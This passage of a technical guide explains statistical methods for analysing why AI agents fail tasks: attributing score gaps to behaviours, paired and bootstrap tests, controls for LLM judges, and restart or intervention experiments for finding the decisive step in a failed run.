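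The timeout rates alone don't show how much of the gap comes from timeouts. For simplicity, we can assume that every timed-out run failed. If all of them had passed, the newer model would have gained 49 points and the older one 29, putting the newer model 13.5 points ahead. That is clearly too generous. For timeouts to account for exactly the 6.5-point gap, about a third of each model's timed-out runs would have to pass with more time (6.5 / (49 − 29) = 32.5%). That is plausible, but someone would have to check it.

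Looking only at the runs that finished doesn't answer the question either. Suppose the older model scored 40% and the newer one 33.5%. The older model then passed 56% of the runs it finished (40 of every 71), and the newer one passed 66% (33.5 of every 51). The newer model looks better by this measure, but the runs it finished in time were probably on easier tasks.

A more direct test is to change the time limit and run both models again. Such a test can also rule out a suspected cause. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a rerun with the token budget quadrupled to 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, so the researcher concluded that the budget probably wasn't a big factor. But many suspected causes aren't settings a researcher can simply change, and for those a count is often the first test available.

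### How much of the gap does a behaviour explain?

Suppose models A and B each have 400 runs on the same tasks. A passes 240 and B passes 200, a gap of 10 percentage points. A judge marked a behaviour, such as trusting an empty search result, in 20 of A's runs and 60 of B's. Eight of each model's marked runs pass.

Counting every failed run with the behaviour as a pass can overstate the behaviour's effect, because it assumes that the agent would always have succeeded without the behaviour, even on tasks it usually fails anyway. In this example, A would gain 12 passes and B would gain 52, bringing both to 252 and making the behaviour appear to explain the entire gap.

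A better estimate uses the model's pass rate on the same tasks in runs without the behaviour. For each model, let *P* be its total passes, *k* its runs with the behaviour, *x* the passes among those runs, and *r* the pass rate of the same tasks without the behaviour. Then:

adjusted passes = *P* − *x* + *r* × *k*

If *r* is 50% for A and 40% for B, the result is very different:

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
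|---|---|---|---|
| Actual passes | 240 (60%) | 200 (50%) | 10 points |
| Passes if every run with the behaviour had passed | 252 (63%) | 252 (63%) | 0 points |
| Expected passes in the runs with the behaviour | 0.50 × 20 = 10 | 0.40 × 60 = 24 | |
| Adjusted passes | 240 − 8 + 10 = 242 (60.5%) | 200 − 8 + 24 = 216 (54%) | 6.5 points |

By this estimate, the behaviour accounts for 3.5 of the 10 points, so most of the gap comes from something else. Removing the behaviour from B alone would narrow the gap by 4 points, because B would gain 16 passes and A's result would not change.

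To calculate *r*, the researcher takes the model's pass rate on each affected task in the runs without the behaviour, then averages these rates, weighting each task by its number of runs with the behaviour. If every run of a task shows the behaviour, there is no pass rate to compare with, so it is better to report that task separately than to use a pass rate from easier tasks.

Even 3.5 points may be too high. If runs without the behaviour are also going better in other ways, removing the behaviour would help less than *r* implies. The same is true if the behaviour follows from an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that has already gone wrong may start to trust empty results, and teaching it to check them wouldn't make the run succeed.

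Estimates for different behaviours shouldn't be summed, because one run can contain several of them. If trusting empty results explains 3.5 points and skipping the final test explains 4, the two together may explain little more than 4. The researcher can estimate their combined share by treating any run with either behaviour as affected and repeating the calculation.

### Testing the difference task by task

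Before anyone estimates the size of an effect, it makes sense to check that the behaviour goes with failure at all. The within-task difference used earlier for run length works here too. For each contested task *t*:

*D*(*t*) = share of failed runs with the behaviour − share of passed runs with the behaviour

Task difficulty can't produce these differences, since each one compares runs of a single task. Suppose eight contested tasks give the following results:

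| Task | *D*(*t*), in percentage points | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +60 | 7 |
| 2 | +40 | 6 |
| 3 | +30 | 5 |
| 4 | +25 | 4 |
| 5 | +20 | 3 |
| 6 | −10 | 2 |
| 7 | +5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | left out |

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test measures how easily chance could produce a pattern this lopsided. It drops the zero difference, ranks the others by size regardless of sign, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones, which gives 2 here. If the behaviour had no connection with failure, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Seven differences have 128 possible combinations of signs, and six of those are at least this lopsided in one direction or the other. The *p*-value is therefore 6/128, or 0.047, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

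The test does not require the differences to follow a bell curve, which suits agent data. But it ignores the number of runs behind each difference. A task with one failed and one passed run can only give a difference of −100, 0 or +100, so it may rank highest despite having the least evidence. Requiring a few failed and a few passed runs per task reduces this problem.

A small *p*-value doesn't mean a large effect. Mehtiyev and Assunção applied the signed-rank test to run length on 416 contested tasks and found an average difference of 4.4 steps, with a *p*-value of about 2 in a billion. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a result, but it could still come from stronger agents taking more steps.

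To report the size of the effect, the researcher can average the differences and attach a standard error, which measures how much the average would vary with a different set of tasks:

SE = √( Σ(*D*(*t*) − mean)² / (*n* × (*n* − 1)) )

In the example, the average over all eight tasks is 21 points, with a standard error of 8. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 40 points, so the behaviour is probably associated with failure, but how strongly is very uncertain.

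Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same paired calculation for comparing two models' scores, with the difference in their scores on each question in place of *D*(*t*). A hard question lowers both models' scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which gives the same answer as the paired *t*-test when there are only two.

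### Resampling whole tasks

Repeated runs of the same task are not independent evidence. Suppose a study has 20 tasks with 20 failed and 20 passed runs each. On one task, the behaviour appears in all 20 failed runs and none of the passed ones. Across the other 19 tasks combined, it appears in 20 failed and 20 passed runs. The totals are 40 of 400 failures (10%) and 20 of 400 passes (5%). A standard test that treats all 800 runs as independent gives a probability below 1% that a gap this large would arise by chance, yet the whole difference comes from one task.

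Resampling whole tasks, a form of the bootstrap, reveals the problem:

1. Draw 20 tasks at random from the 20, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn task together, and calculate the difference again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The unusual task is missing from about 36% of the draws. The average difference in those draws is zero, so the interval will include zero. The researcher has learned something about one task but little about the agent in general.

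The same procedure gives an interval for the 3.5 points of the gap between models A and B that the behaviour explained. Each resample repeats the full calculation, including *r*, because the pass rates without the behaviour are also estimates. If the interval ran from −1 to 8 points, the behaviour might explain most of the gap or none of it.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for these calculations, reports that accounting for repeated sampling of the same item can more than triple the standard error. It also reports that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because its paraphrases of one question aren't independent. It cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40%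 to 60% too small.

None of this corrects for a judge that makes more false alarms on failed runs. The judge makes that mistake on every task, so resampling does not remove it. The researcher has to correct the rates first, as described earlier.

### Many hypotheses, few real ones

An LLM judge can propose 20 differences in a minute. If none of them is real and the researcher tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent.

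The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 20 hypotheses, only *p*-values below 0.0025 count. This is very strict, and it discards many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings among those the researcher accepts:

1. Sort the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *p*-value in position *i* with 0.05 × *i* / *m*.
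3. Find the last position at which the *p*-value is below its limit, and accept that hypothesis and all those before it.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 12 small-looking tasks that no agent solved with 25 similar ones that every agent solved, on 90 features such as the length of the instructions and the number of tests. Five features differed at the 5% level, but with 90 comparisons, chance alone would produce four or five. Only the two smallest *p*-values remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the second narrowly, and those two features measure almost the same thing, namely how many tests, in how many files, a correct fix has to satisfy. Mehtiyev and Assunção themselves found that the differences in tests faded among the very smallest fixes, and they turned to reading the traces instead.

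The correction works only if *m* includes every hypothesis the researcher tested, even abandoned ideas and rewordings of the rubric. Few people keep an accurate count, so testing the suspected cause on a new set of tasks is usually a better safeguard.

### Keeping some tasks aside

A hypothesis drawn from a set of traces will fit those traces, so they can't also confirm it. To test it on separate data, the researcher can randomly divide the tasks into two parts before anyone reads a trace. Judges use the first part to compare runs, propose patterns and help refine the rubrics. The second part stays unread until the researcher has written down the behaviour, the rubric, the expected direction and the test.

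The runs have to be split by task. If a judge finds in some runs of the log-counting task that searching a compressed file as plain text goes with failure, the other runs of that task will almost certainly confirm it, but they can't show whether the pattern matters in other tasks. A pattern this narrow would rarely appear in new tasks, but the broader pattern of mistaking an empty result for a real zero could be tested there.

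Keeping half of the tasks aside makes standard errors about 1.4 times larger, and a study with 20 contested tasks may then be too small to confirm anything. In that case it is probably better to explore with all the existing runs and then test the findings with new runs on new tasks.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) automates a similar division for texts written by two models. A language model reads several texts from each and describes the differences in at most 100 words. A second call receives one of these hypotheses and a single held-out text, without the name of the model that wrote it. It scores from 0 to 100 how likely the text is to come from one of the models if the hypothesis is right. If the hypothesis is useful, that model's texts will tend to score higher. The paper checks this with a Mann–Whitney test,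 which compares the ranks of the scores for equal numbers of held-out texts from each model. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results.

For agent runs, asking the judge whether the behaviour is present is safer than asking it to guess whether the run failed. A judge guessing the outcome could rely on an error message at the end of the trace, so a worthless hypothesis could score well.

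*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a simpler check. A judge scores each document separately, giving 1 if it has a proposed property and 0 if not, and is told to answer no when unsure. The researchers then tally the scores in each set. However, they count a difference as valid if the property is more than 1 percentage point more common in one set. With 400 documents in each set and a property that really occurs in 20% of both, chance alone would produce such a gap in the expected direction about a third of the time.

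A suspected cause that fails the test on the closed tasks may still make a difference, because there may be too little data to show it. The researcher can use an equivalence test to check whether any effect is too small to matter. Before looking at the results, the researcher decides what size of effect would be too small, for instance 5 points either way. The researcher can reasonably drop the hypothesis only if the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests adapted from earlier work that fixed its limits in advance.

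### Same outcomes and swapped marks

The tests described so far apply to measurements on single runs. Two controls can show whether the judge's paired comparisons are useful at all.

In a same-outcome control, the judge receives two passed runs of the same task, with one labeled as failed in an otherwise unchanged prompt. Neither run failed, so the judge's answers show how readily it invents a cause. In a swapped-mark control, the judge receives one failed and one passed run with their marks swapped. If its explanation is based on the traces, it should have trouble explaining the supposed failure of the run that passed.

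Suppose a researcher gives the judge 100 pairs of each kind and counts how often it blames the run marked as failed for each of two faults:

| Fault blamed on the run marked as failed | Correct marks | Swapped marks | Both runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took an empty result for a real zero | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Didn't check its final answer | 40 | 37 | 38 |

The judge reports the second fault, not checking answers, in almost as many passed runs as failed ones, so it doesn't separate success from failure. The complaint may still be true of the passed runs, since many successful agents don't check their answers. A researcher who saw only the results with correct marks would think this fault was more important than the empty-result fault. The judge reports the empty-result fault much more often in runs that really failed, so it is worth counting over all runs, but the control doesn't show that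 it caused the failures.

These controls can fail if a trace reveals the true outcome, for example by ending with a failed test, so the researcher should cut such endings in all conditions. The researcher should also randomize the order of the two traces, in case the judge tends to blame whichever it reads first. The prompt should allow the answer that nothing in the traces explains the marks, so that a judge that detects the swap can report it.

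No published study of agent traces appears to have run either control, though several have come close. In the study by Brown and colleagues described earlier, false notes about the outcome changed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Adding these notes is similar to swapping the marks on single runs. The null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. This is the statistical equivalent of comparing two runs with the same outcome, but it tests the measurement rather than a judge's explanations.

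Shen and colleagues used decoys, which are successful runs given to a judge as if they might contain a failure. In one set of 47 failed runs and ten decoys, judges based on GPT-6 reported a mistake in eight decoys, while a human annotator did so in none and a language model annotator in one. The annotators also found no mistake in a failed run more often than the judges did. The human found none in 11 of 30 failed runs and the language model in 7 of 30, compared with one of 47 for the GPT-6 judges. Ten decoys are too few to estimate a precise rate, but the difference between the judges and the annotators is large.

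The two GPT-6 judges were also much more consistent than the older models. One gave identical answers in all three readings for 15 of 20 runs and the other for 19, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5 and 5 for o3. The GPT-6 judges found fault with most of the successful runs, but a researcher who checked only consistency would have preferred them.

Subtracting the rate in the control from the rate in the real data measures a judge more fairly. *trajectory-judge* did this with faults inserted into clean runs. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 84% of the runs in which the fault had changed the outcome, but this was only 39 percentage points more than among their clean originals. When the fault left the outcome unchanged, the judge flagged 45% of the runs, 5 points more than among their originals. The same subtraction works for paired comparisons. In the invented table, it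 leaves 28 of the 30 reports of a mishandled empty result and 3 of the 40 complaints about unchecked answers.

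## Does the step or reason a judge names cause the failure?

Counting can show that a behaviour is associated with failure across many runs, but not that it caused the failure of any particular run. A judge that explains a single failed run usually names a step, such as a wrong command, and gives a reason. Researchers can test this explanation by restarting the agent from just before the step and from just after it, or by changing the step and letting the agent continue.

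### Where a failure shows and where it starts

An agent may make a mistake long before the first visible sign of it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git records. At step 2, the agent ran a command to move into the repository. The command didn't move it there but printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when git reported that the folder wasn't a repository.

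The error message is a symptom, and the assumption at step 2 looks like the cause. A judge that named step 23 would direct the developer to a git command that had worked. The invented log-counting run has no late symptom, because the agent writes down 58, reports success and stops.

### Labels of the first mistake

Most research on locating failures treats human judgement as correct. People mark the mistake in each failed run, and researchers score a judge by how often it names the same step.

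*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the dataset on which Bi and colleagues later tested AgentScope. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts labeled 184 failures by reading the logs and judging whether correcting a mistake would have changed the outcome, but nobody reran the agents with the mistakes corrected. The labeling took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time.

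Some of these low scores are probably due to unreliable labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. In seven, they found no clear error at the marked step. In nine, the agents made several separate attempts within one run, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

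*AgentDebug* similarly assumes that one root-cause error spreads through an agent's later decisions until the task fails. It sorts these errors by whether they concern memory, reflection, planning, action or the system around the agent.

The largest of these efforts is Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 runs from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Their annotators counted a step as an error if it met three conditions:

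1. It was a decision that committed the agent to something, and not just a look at a file.
2. It was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, without hindsight.
3. It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

The first mistake is the earliest such step. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained one and 0.73 on which step it was. Rahman and colleagues then asked six models to find it:

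| Judge | Software repair | Terminal work | Scientific analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

The scientific runs are much easier partly because they are short, averaging about ten steps, compared with roughly 30 in the other two groups. The judges often came close to the labeled step; GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of it in 48.7% of the software-repair runs. Newer models may well do better, but these figures only measure agreement with human readers, and a judge could agree with them perfectly without naming a cause of the failure.

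Two of Rahman and colleagues' findings suggest that the first mistake often doesn't cause the failure. About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. Software-repair agents usually overlooked their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, mostly because a failing test later exposed the problem.

Rahman and colleagues also found that a software-repair agent's next step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step but only 3.0% of the time after a correct one. They conclude that errors spread from one step to the next. Some probably do, but a hard task would also produce clusters of errors even if no error caused another.

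### Restarting the agent partway through

Shen and colleagues replaced the reader's judgement with a measurement. Let *h*ₜ be the history of a run after *t* steps, with all its messages, commands and outputs. The prefix value is the agent's chance of success from there:

*V*(*h*ₜ) = probability that the agent passes if it resumes after step *t* with its remaining steps

Before the first step, *V* is simply the agent's pass rate on the task. At the end of a failed run it is zero. The loss at step *t* is

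Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ)

The losses over a failed run add up to the pass rate the agent started with, so each step's loss is its share of the failure. A negative loss is a partial recovery. The step with the largest loss is the decisive step.

Suppose restarts of the log-counting task gave the same pass rates as the earlier counts, in which 53 of 100 runs passed overall but only 2 of the 40 that used a plain search. An agent restarted just before the search would choose its command again and pass 53% of the time, compared with 5% if it restarted just after a plain search. The plain search would lower the pass rate by 48 percentage points, while listing the folder at step 1 would not change it.

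To measure *V* at a given step, Shen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Start a fresh container and repeat the recorded commands up to that step. Compare the outputs and the changed files with the record, and drop the run if they differ.
2. Give the agent its recorded messages and let it continue with new random choices.
3. Run the task's own tests on the result.
4. Repeat, and calculate the share of continuations that pass.

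They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step, and from every tenth step later in the run. Where *V* fell by at least 25 points between two of these positions, they searched in between for the step responsible, then raised the number of continuations around the largest drop to 32. They excluded about a quarter of the runs because the commands printed something different the second time, such as a random token.

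The agent was Qwen3.6-27B, a model with downloadable weights, in a minimal scaffold with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and passed 68% of the runs. It passed 77 tasks every time, so they provided no failures to study. It never passed another 28, so those runs could not show a step lowering its chance of success. Shen and colleagues took 47 failed runs from the 21 tasks with between two and six passes and ran 15,576 continuations, about 331 per failed run.

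### What happens at the step a judge names

Four OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) then read each failed run with the Traverse instructions and named the first mistake. This gave 188 answers:

| Where the answer fell | Answers |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| On it, or in the short interval that contains it | 7 |
| After it, but while the agent still had a chance | 45 |
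| After the point of no return | 43 |
| "No mistake" | 26 |

The point of no return is the earliest step from which the agent's measured chance of success stays below 15%. A judge that names a later step can only be describing the consequences of what had already gone wrong.

Shen and colleagues also tested the named steps by continuing each run at least 16 times from just before the step and 16 times from just after it. For 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the agent's chance of success did not drop after the named step, and for nine it dropped by 20 percentage points or more.

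Some of these zeros could be small drops that went undetected. If the agent's chance of success really fell from 55% to 45%, 16 continuations on each side would still show no drop about a third of the time. A fall from 50% to 20% would go undetected only about 5% of the time, so most of the named steps probably lowered that chance only a little, if at all.

One failed run, on a bug in the spacing of Matplotlib charts, shows that judges can name a step well after the run went wrong. The agent passed 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5. At step 6, it decided that a different part of the program must handle the spacing and searched for the relevant files. It passed none of the 32 continuations from the end of that step. The agent had committed to the wrong idea, though the search itself was harmless. Three judges named step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in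 full. OpenAI o3 named step 49, a test run that passed.

The judges were sometimes right. In a run on a Django task, the agent's success rate fell from 7 of 32 to 1 of 32 at step 11, and both GPT-6 judges named that step. GPT-5.5 named step 16, and o3 found no mistake.

In 35 of the 47 failures, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits, compared with 31% of the steps the judges named. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because an agent forms a wrong idea while it is still reading and later writes it into the code, where a judge can see it.

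The two GPT-6 judges also reported a mistake in eight of the ten decoys. These mistakes may be real, since Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful terminal runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. But no step in a successful run can have caused a failure. If a judge finds a plausible mistake in most successful runs, then finding one in a failed run is only weak evidence that the mistake caused the failure.

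A second, weaker agent gave similar results. Qwen3.5-9B passed 34% of its runs, and Shen and colleagues measured 60 of its failures with another 20,720 continuations. The chance of success did not drop at 63% of the tested labels, and 14 of 240 answers matched the decisive step. But this agent often ran out of steps, including in 58% of the continuations, which is above the 35% limit that Shen and colleagues had set for a reliable measurement.

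A human annotator with a software background did somewhat better than the judges, but not well. The annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 each labelled 30 of the first agent's failures without knowing the outcomes. The annotator named the decisive step in two runs and Claude in one. Of the labelled steps that had been measured, five of the annotator's ten and nine of Claude's 12 showed no drop. Both had almost never found fault with a decoy, so a reader who rarely raises false alarms can still miss the decisive step.

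### Does restarting at the label help?

Shen and colleagues then estimated what an agent would gain by giving up at a given step and starting the task over with its remaining steps. Their measured restart point is the first step at which starting over beats continuing by at least ten points.

| When the agent starts over | Failed runs rescued | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
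| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the decisive step | 26% | 56% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 32% | 37% |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 16% | 36% |
| At o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always at step 10 | 37% | 37% |

The last column covers runs drawn at random from the affected tasks, including runs that would have succeeded. On these runs, the restart point raises expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while every judge lowers it.

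However, the comparison favors the first two methods. Shen and colleagues had no measurements for successful runs, so they assumed that these methods would never interrupt one, but that the judges would interrupt successful runs as often as they flagged decoys. If GPT-6.1 Sol's labels were also assumed never to interrupt a successful run, they would probably do at least as well as the measured restart point, since they rescue slightly more of the failed runs. Restarting every failed run at step 10 rescues even more, so the number of steps the agent has left seems to matter most here.

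The 57% is also optimistic. In 13 of the 30 runs with a restart point, that point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting there helps only if one already knows the run will fail. Shen and colleagues checked the 30 restart points with 240 real fresh runs. These passed 39% of the time, less than the predicted 45% but more than the 26% for continuing.

The restart figures are therefore good evidence against letting these judges interrupt live runs, because the judges would stop too many that were going well. The figures are weaker evidence on whether a judge can explain a run that has already failed. The lack of a drop at two-thirds of the labels is stronger evidence on that question.

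### The case for the judges

In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the total loss. In one such run, on the mathematics library SymPy, the agent still had a chance of about 60% at step 7, when it formed a wrong idea about the bug. That chance disappeared over the next twenty steps as the agent pursued the idea. Both GPT-6 judges named step 7. The largest single loss came at step 6 but made up only a fifth of the total, so naming step 7 seems at least as useful to a developer.

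Even where one step stands out, the measurement can miss it. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known decisive step, it found that exact step in only 28% of repeats and came within three steps in 47%. A perfect judge would therefore have matched the measured step in only about 50 of the 188 answers, but the real judges matched only seven.

The step limit may also cause part of a late fall in *V*, because a continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left. When Shen and colleagues measured ten runs again with the full 100 steps after every restart, the decisive step moved later in four of them.

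The choice of judges also limits the conclusion. All four main judges came from OpenAI, and the two GPT-6 models gave the same answer on 44 of the 47 failures, so they hardly count as separate opinions. Claude and the human had similar trouble, but they provided few labels.

The labels also carry some information. The steps the GPT-6 judges named, together with one step on either side, accounted for 16% of the total loss, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on first-mistake labels and used it to choose the most promising of an agent's several attempts. This raised success on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 90.2%. But Scout only has to tell good runs from bad ones, which it can do without finding the step that caused a bad run to fail.

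Perhaps most important for failure analysis, Shen and colleagues tested whether judges named the right step, not whether they gave the right reason. The three judges that named step 17 of the Matplotlib run were 11 steps late, but if they blamed the agent's wrong diagnosis, their explanation was right. A researcher who counts failure patterns over hundreds of runs may need only the explanation. The Who&When results offer a little support for using judges this way. The judges usually named the wrong step, but with all three ways of questioning them, they correctly identified which agent in one system made decisive errors most often. Nobody has yet used restarts to test whether the patterns a judge lists most often are the ones that cause the most failures.

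### Decisive errors in 1,184 terminal runs

Restarts are expensive, so larger studies still rely on readers. Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people then checked each run and settled the final version. They marked three moments:

| Moment | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error, which determines the eventual failure | 7 |
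| Lock-in, after which the agent never recovers | about 12 |
| First visible sign of failure | about 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through. In 57.9% of failures, Zhao and colleagues attributed this error to the agent misusing information it already had, most often through an unchecked assumption. In another 32.8%, they attributed it to a lack of knowledge or skill.

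The two annotators agreed closely on the timing, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, but they both started from the same drafts and would probably have agreed less without them. The model that wrote the drafts matched human readers on only 24.6% of the terminal runs in Traverse.

Zhao and colleagues are also clear that lock-in means only that they saw no recovery in that run, so recovery may still have been possible. They place lock-in at step 6 in the website example, but the agent could presumably still have moved its files into the repository when git reported the problem at step 23. Restarts from step 22 would show how often the agent does this.

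These moments are harder to recognize during a run than in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the beginning of a run and had it judge whether the run had already locked in. Its positive answers were correct 82% of the time. But even when given the task's requirements, it identified only 28.8% of the runs that had locked in, and it rarely gave a warning in advance.

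The timing seems to match the restart study, where the median decisive step came 28% of the way through a run. This is weak confirmation, because two methods can agree on average timing while picking different steps in every run. For example, the median step named by the GPT-6 judges came 23% of the way through, but the judges almost never named the measured decisive step.

### Different meanings of "decisive"

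The methods can also disagree because they are looking for different things:

- For Zhang and colleagues, the decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would lead to success, provided that the later steps are put right as well. With that much help, correcting almost any early mistake would rescue the run, so the definition comes close to "the first mistake".
- *Who Broke the System?* (2026) replaces a single action with the ideal one and lets the same agents carry on unaided. The earliest replacement that leads to success marks the decisive step. This requires someone who knows the ideal action.
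- For Zhao and colleagues, it is the error that determined the failure, as people see it after reading the whole run.
- For Shen and colleagues, it is the step at which this particular agent's chance of success fell most.

The last definition compares a step with what the same agent usually does, which can make a habitual mistake look minor. Suppose an agent runs the log-counting task 100 times, using the plain search in 95 runs and `zgrep` in the other five. It passes 5% of the time after a plain search and 85% of the time after `zgrep`. Just before the search, its chance of passing is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 85% = 9%. The plain search lowers that chance by only four points, from 9% to 5%. But a human reader would call the search decisive, and replacing it with `zgrep` would raise the chance to 85%.

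A step with no measured drop may therefore still be worth correcting. Shen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent passed at least a quarter of the time. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because the agent can still make a mistake habitually once it has taken a certain path. Their selection also excludes every task the agent always fails, and developers may care about those most.

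### Changing the suspected cause

A habitual mistake shows up if the researcher changes the step instead of letting the agent choose again. Repairing the InterCode puzzles and rerunning them was an intervention of this kind on the environment. Ma and colleagues' DoVer system (short for "do, then verify") intervenes in the middle of a run by a team of agents:

1. A language model divides the failed run into separate attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
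2. It names a suspected mistake in each attempt and gives a reason.
3. It turns this into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the coordinating agent sends to another agent.
4. The agents continue from the edited message. DoVer repeats this three times.

DoVer counts a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts the suspicion as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns but made little or no progress, and as partially validated if they followed the edit and got measurably closer to the solution. All other cases are inconclusive.

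| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that passed | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench part | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Who&When, GAIA part | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a separate set of school mathematics problems, 49.0% of the reruns passed. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is very old by late-2026 standards.

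The refuted cases show that an intervention can expose a wrong diagnosis made from reading the trace. In one, the agents had to find a train's arrival time. The model attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. When DoVer told the agent to open the file, it did, but the run still failed. Without the rerun, a developer might have spent time improving the file search.

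An inconclusive result can also be useful. In another case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and repaired the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

A success after an edit is harder to interpret because the agents might have succeeded without it. The agents' random choices differ in each rerun, and Ma and colleagues' main results include no reruns from the same point without the edit. If the agents would pass 30% of unchanged reruns, then after an edit with no effect they would still pass at least two of three reruns 22% of the time, and DoVer would count that edit as validated.

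*ReplayRCA* (2026) includes the missing comparison. It restores the state before a suspected action, substitutes another action and lets the same agent continue five times. It then repeats the original action at the same point and lets the agent continue another five times. The effect of the change is the difference between the two pass rates:

effect = pass rate after the new action − pass rate after the original action

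Five continuations of each kind are enough to estimate an average over many failures, but too few to judge a single failure. If the agent passes half the time with or without a change, the change will still appear to raise the pass rate by 40 percentage points or more in 17% of tests.

Even with this control, an edit can help without correcting the cause. The model that writes it has read the whole failed run and may slip in a useful hint. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each rescue the same run, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the step it changed was the only cause. A third group of reruns with a general reminder helps to separate a specific correction from extra care. For the log-counting task, 50 reruns of each kind might give these results:

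| What the agent finds when it resumes after step 2 | Runs passed |
|---|---|
| The original plain search and its output | 3 of 50 |
| The same, plus a reminder to check its work | 12 of 50 |
| A `zgrep` search and its output | 42 of 50 |

Here the reminder helps a little, but most of the gain comes from the right search. This would be strong evidence that the plain search caused that run to fail.

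It would not show that compressed files cause trouble in other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests a suspected cause more widely by building new tasks with the same condition and checking whether the same agent errs again. It looks for errors that different tasks share, such as finishing a computation without delivering the result. An agent makes this error if it analyses data but never saves the spreadsheet, or queries a database but never exports the result. For the log-counting agent, a new task might ask for the number of customers in a set of compressed lists, and a matching task might use the same lists uncompressed. If the agent fails only the compressed version, the problem extends beyond server logs.
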